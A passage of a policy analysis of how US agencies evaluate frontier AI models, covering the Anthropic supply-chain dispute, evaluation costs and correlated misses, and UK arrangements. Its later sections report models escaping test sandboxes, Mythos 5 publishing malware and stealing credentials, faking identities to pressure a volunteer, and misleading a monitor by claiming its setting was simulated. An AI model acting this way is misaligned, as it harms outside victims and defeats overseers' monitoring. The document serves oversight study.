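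One argument for having several approvers is that different uses of a model require different knowledge to judge. The head of appeals knows how a missing medical report affects a claimant, and a security specialist knows what an attacker can do with an open account. Few people know both, and hardly anyone also knows how a brigade crosses a river. Another argument is that if one person approved models for the whole government, a single mistake could put a faulty model into both the benefits office and the planning staff's headquarters.

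Separate signatures provide less protection than their number implies, though. Even with seven signatures, a wrong benefits letter can be missed because most of the signers never look at letters. Only the official who accepts the AI risk and the independent reviewer are likely to see the relevant test results.

It seems better to have one approver for each use than one for each model. In the benefits office, the head of appeals would receive the security package, the impact assessment and any unclassified capability findings, and would make the final decision. OMB's advice to choose someone accountable for the result already supports this arrangement. The authorizing official and the chief AI officer would each keep the power to refuse, because the head of appeals may want the system too badly to judge it fairly.

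## What happens when an evaluating agency is also a customer?

An agency that badly wants to use a model may not judge it fairly, whether it is a benefits office or a security agency. The NSA decides which models exceed the classified cyber threshold, and it also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Its parent, the Department of War, tests the models it buys and can exclude their developers from its work. In March 2026 the department excluded Anthropic, and the resulting court papers show how it reached that decision.

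### NSA's conflicting jobs

The NSA gathers foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into foreign networks, and its director also oversees the security of national security systems. Executive Order 14409 added the job of judging models' cyber capabilities. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 then gave the NSA a role in both writing test methods and supplying models for security missions.

Testing safeguards, defending networks and gathering intelligence call for different things from the same model. Suppose a model agrees to write an exploit in nine of ten attempts. A safeguards tester would count those nine as failures, while an NSA operator ordered to enter a foreign network would count the one refusal as the failure. If the model finds a flaw in widely used software, NSA's defenders should want the maker to fix it, but its intelligence officers may prefer to keep it secret while a target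 abroad still uses that software.

The conflict could bias a finding in either direction. The order offers the government early access only to covered models, so an agency that wants early access has some reason to classify a new model as covered. An agency that already relies on the developer has a reason to be lenient, because an alarming result could delay the next version. There is no public evidence that NSA has done either, but the benchmark and the results are secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to find any.

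Civilian agencies can also want fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic worked with the government on a fix. A neutral evaluator might have approved of those refusals, because questions about pathogens from a stranger are a real concern, but the agency had good reason to object.

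That episode supports the best argument for letting customers evaluate models, which is that they know their missions and threats better than anyone else. Customers also suffer when a tool fails, so they have good reason to test its reliability. They have less reason to look hard for harm to other people, such as Americans whose messages a surveillance tool collects by mistake. A customer's tests therefore seem more trustworthy as evidence that a model works than as evidence that it won't hurt others.

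Some checks exist. The NSA director must consult other officials before designating a model, and two White House officials review the standard test methods. To exclude a supplier as a security risk, the Department of War must by law make written findings and notify Congress, and the supplier can sue. Anthropic's case tested these last checks.

### The limits Anthropic kept

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute and relies mostly on undisputed facts. Security agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but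 prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Under Secretary of War Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a surveillance system might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

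The department's main argument was that the law already binds the military, so a further limit would let a company veto lawful operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on that call. The department relied heavily on Claude in combat. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Central Command used it to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury.

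Michael also cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation to a contractor. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

### From ultimatum to government-wide ban

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats conflict, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

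The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as War six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. GSA removed Claude from USAi, the Treasury ended its use, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which was to lead the testing of AI models for nuclear risks under the 2024 plan, told its teams to pause work that used Claude.

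The agencies cited the president's order in their messages, and the court's account does not mention any tests by the agencies themselves. If the benefits office had relied on Claude, it would have lost access to it over a dispute about weapons and surveillance, no matter how well Claude summarised appeals.

A preliminary injunction on 26 March restored the earlier position for most purposes. In April, news reports cited by the California court said that NSA and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. NSA is part of the department that had called Anthropic a threat to national security.

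### Was there a technical evaluation?

The designation does not appear to have been based on one. The only analysis behind it was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead, and later explained that reorganisations had given his office responsibility for AI risks. Two days after signing it, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

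The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model might "drift", and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic responded with evidence, which the government did not dispute, that deployed models do not change by themselves and that the company can't reach, alter or shut down the copies on the department's systems. The department and cloud companies also test each new version on prompts that resemble real work before approving it. The government did not mention this testing in its record or explain why it would miss the dangers Michael described.

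In court, the government stopped relying on the risk that Anthropic would interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might poison a future version of Claude. This worry is harder to dismiss, because ordinary tests can miss a well-hidden backdoor. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models, so the remaining difference was that the department did not trust Anthropic.

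The department could have tested the narrower claim that Claude's training makes it refuse work the military needs. It could have given the model several hundred lawful tasks and counted the refusals. The ruling does not describe any such test, and the only refusals it discusses came from the commercial version at the disease-control agency.

### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

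| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 2–1, 25 September |
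| Position in early December | Permanent injunction in place | Designation in force, with a request for rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin in California held that the designation was arbitrary and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the department had omitted the legally required discussion of less intrusive measures. Her order covers the president's ban too, but agencies can still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

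The appeals court in Washington read its statute much more broadly. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" its design, whatever the company's motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but found "ample support" for the department's fear that Claude would not perform authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also rejected the constitutional claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces restrictions.

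The different definitions of risk explain much of the split. The majority needed no test results because Anthropic itself said that it trains restrictions into Claude. But all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the department could probably designate any of them after a serious enough disagreement.

Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that this would discourage safeguards, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. The department's best reply is that it acted against one company after months of negotiation, and that a refusal in combat could lead to deaths.

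Two of the judges had suggested in May that a model's unpredictability could itself justify treating the model as a risk. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a real problem, but it is a reason to test every supplier's model rather than to prefer a competitor's.

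Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided by early December.

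In the meantime, the benefits office may use Claude. The department can bar the planning staff from using it and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The difference is not based on any test of how well Claude does either office's job.

### Suppliers without an off switch

Three months after the designation, NSPM-11 turned the department's complaint into a general rule. Security agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of a mission system, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The last phrase might apply to the whole list or only to modifications. If it applies only to modifications, a supplier could not hold an off switch even with the government's consent.

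The memorandum also requires the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. The requirement extends to those companies' work as subcontractors. NSPM-11 does not define a pattern, so the agencies that are customers largely decide whether a supplier has shown one.

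Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Unlike the civilian waivers of minimum practices, these exceptions let an agency keep dealing with a company it would otherwise have to drop. Without them, evaluators could lose access to an excluded developer's model, even if it were the most dangerous one available. But an agency could also describe ordinary use as testing and keep using the model for a year.

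The rule on supplier control can conflict with a supplier's responsibility to fix an unsafe product. Suppose a supplier finds that a certain phrase in a report makes its model ignore instructions. The supplier can add a filter to the benefits office's online service that afternoon, or take the model down. For the copy on the planning staff's classified servers, it can only warn the government and wait. Claude was already deployed this way on the department's systems. The company couldn't alter a deployed copy, and could fix the model itself only by training a replacement for the department to test and approve.

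If approval takes six weeks, the planning staff will spend them with a faulty tool or none.

The rule still addresses a real danger, because a supplier could use an off switch to win a dispute, and a hacker who broke into the supplier could use it too. But export controls caused the 19-day suspension of Anthropic's models in June, so one part of the government had cut off others. A rule about companies can't prevent that unless the agency runs its own copy of the model.

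A supplier that twice withdrew unsafe models might also seem to fit the forbidden pattern of conduct. Contracts could avoid most of these problems with two requirements. The supplier would have to report a dangerous fault within hours, and a named officer would have to decide by a deadline whether to install the fix, stop the system or accept the risk. The military would keep control, and the supplier could prove it had given a warning.

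### Can a customer make voluntary testing compulsory?

The government's buying power also affects testing before release, which Executive Order 14409 calls voluntary. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, argues that this means little to a company that wants federal contracts, because the government is its customer, rule-writer and gatekeeper at once. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes three ways the testing could become compulsory without a licensing law:

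- Congress could require it for products that agencies buy, as it did with accessibility for people with disabilities.
- The White House could have officials write it into purchasing rules.
- An agency could favour bidders that had taken part, with no general rule at all.

The last of these is the quickest and the hardest for outsiders to notice. Suppose the benefits office receives two nearly equal bids, and only one supplier's model has been through the classified review. The office can't see the results, and the review didn't test benefits letters, but officials may still feel safer choosing the reviewed model. The losing company will probably volunteer for the review next time. Later the office could make the review a minimum requirement.

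The pressure can also reach companies that never sell to the government directly. Tillipman points to an Energy Department clause on "unbiased AI" that applies to subcontractors at every level. A similar clause on testing could bind a developer whose model is built into another firm's case-management software.

Her precedents are good evidence that voluntary schemes become requirements, but they also suggest that this can take a long time. FedRAMP began as guidance and became a practical condition of selling cloud services to agencies before Congress put it into law. She traces the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification to a 2010 executive order, but officials did not finalise the scheme until 2025.

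Her article appeared in June, before the testing framework existed, and cites no contract that required participation. The finished framework would also be awkward to use as a contract condition, because officials have not published its terms and it reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

The Anthropic dispute only partly supports Tillipman's argument. It shows how much a supplier can lose by defying the government, but Anthropic had cooperated with government testing since 2024, and the dispute was about limits on use, not testing. OpenAI's readiness to submit Astra for review is what she would predict, although the company may also have found the tests useful. The word "voluntary" seems to describe the law accurately but is misleading for the few large developers that compete for federal work. It is probably much more accurate for a developer with no government customers.

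According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner would make NSA review compulsory, with penalties. This would at least make the obligation visible, but NSA would still be judging models it may want to use. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common method and that accredited outside assessors do much of the testing. Under this proposal, NSA would contribute classified threat details but would not control the designation.

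Her plan handles the conflict of interest better, because CAISI has no hacking missions of its own. She concedes that the centre would need more money and legal backing. It would also need protection from the White House, whose officials have moved closer to running it since she wrote.

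## What do overlapping evaluations cost, and what do they catch?

NSA's conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone else test the same models, and so is the chance that any evaluator will make a mistake. But a second evaluation takes specialists and time, and it may miss what the first one missed. Evaluations overlap only if they examine the same thing. The benefits office's test on closed appeals and the planning staff's exercises don't overlap, because neither could replace the other.

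### What repetition costs

In an example with invented numbers, six agencies want to use the same model. Each needs 10 staff-weeks of common tests, such as tests of what the model can do without its safeguards, and 4 staff-weeks of tests on its own data and tasks. If the agencies work separately, they need 6 × (10 + 4) = 84 staff-weeks. If one agency runs the common tests for all six, they need 10 + (6 × 4) = 34 staff-weeks. This saves 50 staff-weeks, or about a year of one specialist's work.

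Coordination would use up some of this saving. The agencies have to agree on the tests, write up the results in enough detail for others to rely on, and check that everyone has the same version of the model. If that takes more than about eight staff-weeks per agency, sharing saves nothing. With only two agencies, the saving before coordination is 10 staff-weeks, so the limit on coordination time is five each. Sharing therefore saves the most when many agencies use the same model and most of the testing is common to all of them. The rule that agencies reuse FedRAMP assessments follows the same logic.

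The real figures are incomplete and mostly measure time. OpenAI's FedRAMP approval took months, and Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months. Repeating such work for every agency would delay a model far longer than ten weeks of common tests. Thorough investigations of a model's behaviour are also slow. Anthropic has given METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, an initial eight weeks to examine a handful of incidents. That is nearly twice the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 offers the government for a whole model.

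Public figures for CAISSI's annual budget range from $10 million to $15 million, probably because they count different funds. NIST put the budget at $11.0 million and planned to raise it to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. IFP, a think tank, uses $15 million and considers that too little for the centre's tasks. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because it was too early to know what the centre would need, FedScoop reports. The classified review has no new money because the executive order relies on existing appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service.

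If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, or about $5,000 a week, the 50 staff-weeks in the example cost $250,000, which six federal agencies could easily afford. But $11 million would pay for only 44 specialists for a year, even if CAISI bought no computing power. The larger problem with repeating tests is probably that a chemist who spends ten weeks redoing another agency's test can't spend that time testing the next model.

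The other large drawback is delay. The government's interventions in June kept new OpenAI and Anthropic models from most customers for two to three weeks, although overlapping tests didn't cause either delay. Two 30-day reviews take two months if done one after the other, or one month if both teams work at once and the developer can support them. An outside assessor for NSA's benchmark would face the same choice. Delays also keep defenders, such as hospitals and banks, from using a new model to repair their software.

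### When two reviewers miss the same flaw

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for overlap, objecting to the treatment of all duplication in government as waste. Engineers duplicate parts on purpose so that a car with one failed brake can still stop. If two brakes each fail once in 100 uses, for unrelated reasons, both fail together only once in 10,000. Landau's argument depends on the failures being unrelated, because a second brake that uses the same leaking fluid line adds very little.

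Evaluators have a lot of shared fluid lines. They read the same papers, run many of the same benchmarks, and often get the same version of a model from the same developer. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a flaw with probability q, and their misses have correlation r. The probability that both miss it is

q² + r·q(1 − q).

If r is 0, the reviewers miss flaws independently and the formula gives q². If r is 1, they always miss the same flaws, so the formula gives q and the second reviewer adds nothing. The table uses q = 0.3.

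| Correlation of misses | Both reviewers miss the flaw | Extra flaws the second reviewer catches, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5 |
| 1 | 30% | 0 |

Agencies could estimate r by planting known flaws in test systems. If two teams each missed 60 of 200 planted flaws, including 39 that both missed, the correlation would be 0.5. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but even a rough figure would help an agency decide whether to pay for a second team.

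A second search of Anthropic's records found a security incident that the first had missed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, a July review of 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The AI agent used to search the records missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while collecting records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. The August search succeeded because it covered different records, and repeating the July search might well have missed the incident again. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Claude read the 9.2 million records that a simpler filter had flagged, so the scan could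 still have missed cases that Claude tends to misjudge.

The incidents in this episode were highly correlated. All four happened in tests that one outside company, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that Irregular made the same mistake with some of OpenAI's models, accidentally giving them internet access. Test reports from both developers therefore depended on one contractor's network settings, though an official who received them might reasonably have counted them as two separate sources of evidence about how well the industry contained its models.

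Overlapping evaluations seem to benefit more from different methods than from extra people. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three main incidents and found that the filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A second monitor reading the same reasoning would probably have made the same mistake, but the filters didn't depend on that reasoning because they reacted to the attack itself.

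### False alarms and the value of a second review

Reviewers can also object to a harmless model. If two reviewers each independently raise a false alarm on 10% of harmless models, and either can stop a release, they will stop 1 − 0.9² = 19% of those models. An agency can approve something dangerous or hold back something safe. *Acceptable Risks* (1997), by the political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann, examines the trade-off between these errors at NASA and the Food and Drug Administration. Requiring every unit to approve usually makes the first error rarer and the second more common, and letting any one unit approve has the opposite effect.

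The table applies this to two independent reviewers who each miss 30% of flaws and raise false alarms on 10% of harmless models.

| Rule for stopping a release | Flawed models released | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 10% |
| Either of two reviewers can stop it | 9% | 19% |
| Both reviewers must object | 51% | 1% |

Under the last rule, adding a second reviewer makes the public less safe. So it matters what happens when CAISI and NSA disagree, and no public US rule seems to settle this. Both reviews are voluntary, so the outcome presumably depends on how the developer and the White House react to the more worried agency.

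Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a flaw that would cost $1 billion if nobody caught it. With one reviewer, who misses 30% of flaws, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.30 × $1 billion = $15 million. Adding a second reviewer whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's cuts the miss rate to 19.5% and the expected loss to $9.75 million. The second review therefore reduces the expected loss by $5.25 million, about a hundred times the $50,000 that ten staff-weeks would cost at the rate above.

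False alarms can still make a second review cost more than it is worth. If the two reviewers' false alarms are independent, the second reviewer stops another 9% of harmless models, or 8.55% of all models, because 95% are harmless. If each needless stop costs $40 million in lost sales and delayed repairs, the expected cost rises by $3.42 million per model, which leaves a benefit of $1.83 million before subtracting the reviewer's pay. That benefit disappears when a needless stop costs about $61 million. If the reviewers' false alarms are as correlated as their misses, the second reviewer stops fewer additional models, and the break-even cost of a needless stop rises to about $123 million.

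All of these inputs are guesses, and the calculation assumes that an alarm prevents the whole loss. A developer that reacts by adding a weak filter would prevent much less. With the same probabilities, ten staff-weeks of repeated work would be justified only if the flaw would cost at least about $9.5 million. A second review therefore seems easy to justify for a model that might help someone attack a power grid, but much harder for a tool that sorts the benefits office's internal post.

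The calculation also assumes that the first reviewer works just as hard after the second one arrives. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear safety, doubts this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). People may do less when they think someone else will catch their errors, and managers may take more risks with a system because it has a backup. He adds that extra parts can introduce failures that bring down the whole system. If two relaxed reviewers each miss 45% of flaws instead of 30%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, almost 33% of flaws get past both, which is more than the 30% one careful reviewer would miss.

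Two agencies evaluating the same frontier model could easily each leave work to the other. CAISI might skip a difficult hacking test because NSA has a classified one, while NSA assumes that CAISI has covered the basics. A benefits office might then let the model edit records because two federal bodies have reviewed the model. The agencies could partly prevent this by each writing down its conclusions and what it didn't test before seeing the other's.

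### Models that recognise tests

Some flaws might stay hidden from every reviewer because the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more broadly that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

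The 96% does not by itself show that awareness changed behavior, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic came closer to measuring an effect when it used tools that read a model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of the records from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. An agency would most want to know how those choices changed, and whether for better or worse, but cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of this.

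OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* found that models which often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. A model may treat a warning in an obviously artificial setting as part of a game. If so, the test would produce false alarms as well as, or instead of, missed flaws. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the results remained useful for comparing models even though the measured rates were inaccurate.

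Adding reviewers can't solve this problem if they all use tests the model can recognise. Suppose a flaw has a 20% chance of staying hidden in every such test, and otherwise each reviewer independently has a 12.5% chance of missing it. One reviewer would miss it 30% of the time, as before. Two would both miss it about 21% of the time, and three would all miss it about 20% of the time. A hundred reviewers would still all miss it 20% of the time, because the model behaves the same way in all their tests.

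More varied evidence could get below that limit. OpenAI combines fixed tests, observations from real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. A customer such as the benefits office could contribute observations from real use that CAISSI can't, because the customer's staff see the model in ordinary work. But rare failures may take a long time to appear in that work, and filters that block bad actions also hide what the model would have done.

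In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked people while reasoning, on poor grounds, that they were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The advice seems right, since otherwise evaluators could dismiss any bad behaviour in a test if the model doubted that the test was real. Following it will produce some false alarms, because some models probably do behave worse when they think nothing is at stake.

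Even good reviewers can't find a flaw if nobody has thought of the right test. Anthropic admits that it saw no warning of misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's in its pre-release audits. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one. In a recreation of this kind, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

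### Tests that cause harm

Sagan's main example was guarding nuclear sites. Hiring more guards makes it harder for outsiders to get in, but also makes it more likely that one of the guards is a thief. Evaluating frontier models that have few or no safeguards raises a similar problem. If each evaluator has a 1% chance per year of letting such a model be stolen or misused, the yearly risk with six independent evaluators is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. The 1% is invented. Remote access would lower the risk, but classified tests may require a copy inside a government facility. Agencies that share results need fewer copies and accounts, which is a reason to share even when they have plenty of staff.

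The incidents of summer 2026 showed that a model can do damage during testing even if nobody has stolen it. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's models needed no such skill to reach the internet, because a misconfiguration had left them connected even though they had been told they were offline.

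In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried to find money for a phone number before it found a free email provider. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the stolen credentials to get into the company's database.

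In July, Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than a fault in the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The first explanation was convenient for Anthropic. It might not have reached the second without the prospect of an outside review, though it had also planned a deeper analysis of its own.

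AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, described in its *Incident Report*. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, deliberately with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, and the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

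Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) went wrong. One of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did too. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because some of the exercises wrongly led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed. In another test with a similar fault, AISI accidentally set a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

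AISI's alarm went off when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier. Obsolete points out that the exercise started four days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face and asks why AISI didn't have better controls by then. AISI concedes that it was too slow to revisit an old judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk. When there are several evaluators, each can learn from the others' accidents, but in this case AISI didn't do so in time.

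The total number of cases is uncertain. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party. Its author, who co-founded a security company, counts over 80. Both counts mix serious break-ins with much smaller lapses, and the author sells security services, so the figures are better evidence that the problem is widespread than of how dangerous it is.

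### The October practices

On 16 October, CAISSI, NSA and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate powerful AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, and a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten practices, which fall into five stages.

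| Stage | Examples of what evaluators should do | Where it would have mattered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Allow network access only to approved addresses, and tell the agent what is out of bounds | Anthropic's prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope |
| Detect | Monitor the model, its software and the network in real time, and attack the monitors to test them | AISI noticed the activity only through general security monitoring |
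| Respond | Preserve evidence, pause similar agents, and check findings with models from another family | Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor |
| Recover | Verify that the new controls would have caught the incident before restarting | Anthropic tried its new monitors on the recorded incidents |
| Report | Tell affected parties, then the government and the public | Two organisations hadn't noticed that Claude had broken in |

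Most of this is ordinary computer security, and the first stage alone would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and AISI. A list of approved addresses might not have stopped the OpenAI models, which found a new way out. The practices therefore advise evaluators to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. They also single out any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

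The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. CAISSI tests these models, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the centre drew on its own testing experience. The guidance is voluntary for government evaluators as well as companies. It recommends that senior leaders accept the risk before a test begins, which would require another sign-off from them. It also recommends that organisations voluntarily report control incidents to both CAISSI and NSA.

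The definition leaves out some dangers. If a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter hijacks the benefits office's model, the model's action counts as instructed, so it isn't a control incident, although it may be a cybersecurity incident under older rules. The TechRadar article also criticizes the guidance for neglecting the victims, who were not testing AI. This is only partly fair, since one of the ten practices is to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised. But the practices are voluntary, and the article gives examples of slow notification, including a breach that OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about.

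Following the practices will make each evaluation take more staff time. Suppose a properly isolated and monitored test site takes five staff-weeks to set up for each new model, and only the common tests need one. The six agencies in the first example would then need 114 staff-weeks working separately and 39 working together, so sharing would save 75 staff-weeks instead of 50. Two teams could also write their own tests and run them at one secure site, which would keep some of the benefit of a second opinion without a second copy of the model. A mistake at the site would still affect both teams, and a wrong network setting like the one at Irregular would expose both teams' tests at once.

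## How do the United Kingdom and the European Union divide the work?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same work as CAISSI, with more money and more freedom to publish. Like CAISSI, it can't compel developers to hand over their models. The European Union can, but its law leaves military uses to the member states.

### The British institute and its partners

AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the government's science department. According to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), it changed its name in February 2025 to reflect its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, while other teams dealt with bias and discrimination.

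The science department no longer exists. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced on 22 July that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had redistributed its functions and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. AISI is still in a civilian department, but one that also leads the adoption of AI across the Civil Service and so wants officials to use more of it. Like CAISSI, though, AISI has no hacking missions, so the conflict seems milder than NSA's.

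Press reports comparing AISI's budget with CAISI's $10 million suggest that AISI has roughly $60 million to $80 million a year. Its technical team had more than 30 researchers in May 2024, according to AISI, and more than 100 people by 2025. In October the Treasury announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which is separate from AISI's budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

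AISI's main security partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* reports that AISI was to build on NCSC's expertise and work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research. AISI and NCSC have since published advice on how defenders can use advanced AI. After AISI's own incident in July, NCSC helped it tighten internet access and add live monitoring. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests, and the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

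No public British rule gives NCSC or GCHQ a power like NSA's to designate models, so the intelligence agencies appear to advise a civilian tester. The 2025 statement also named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, as a partner. It is not public which tests the laboratory helps with, or whether the ministry gets results that AISI doesn't publish.

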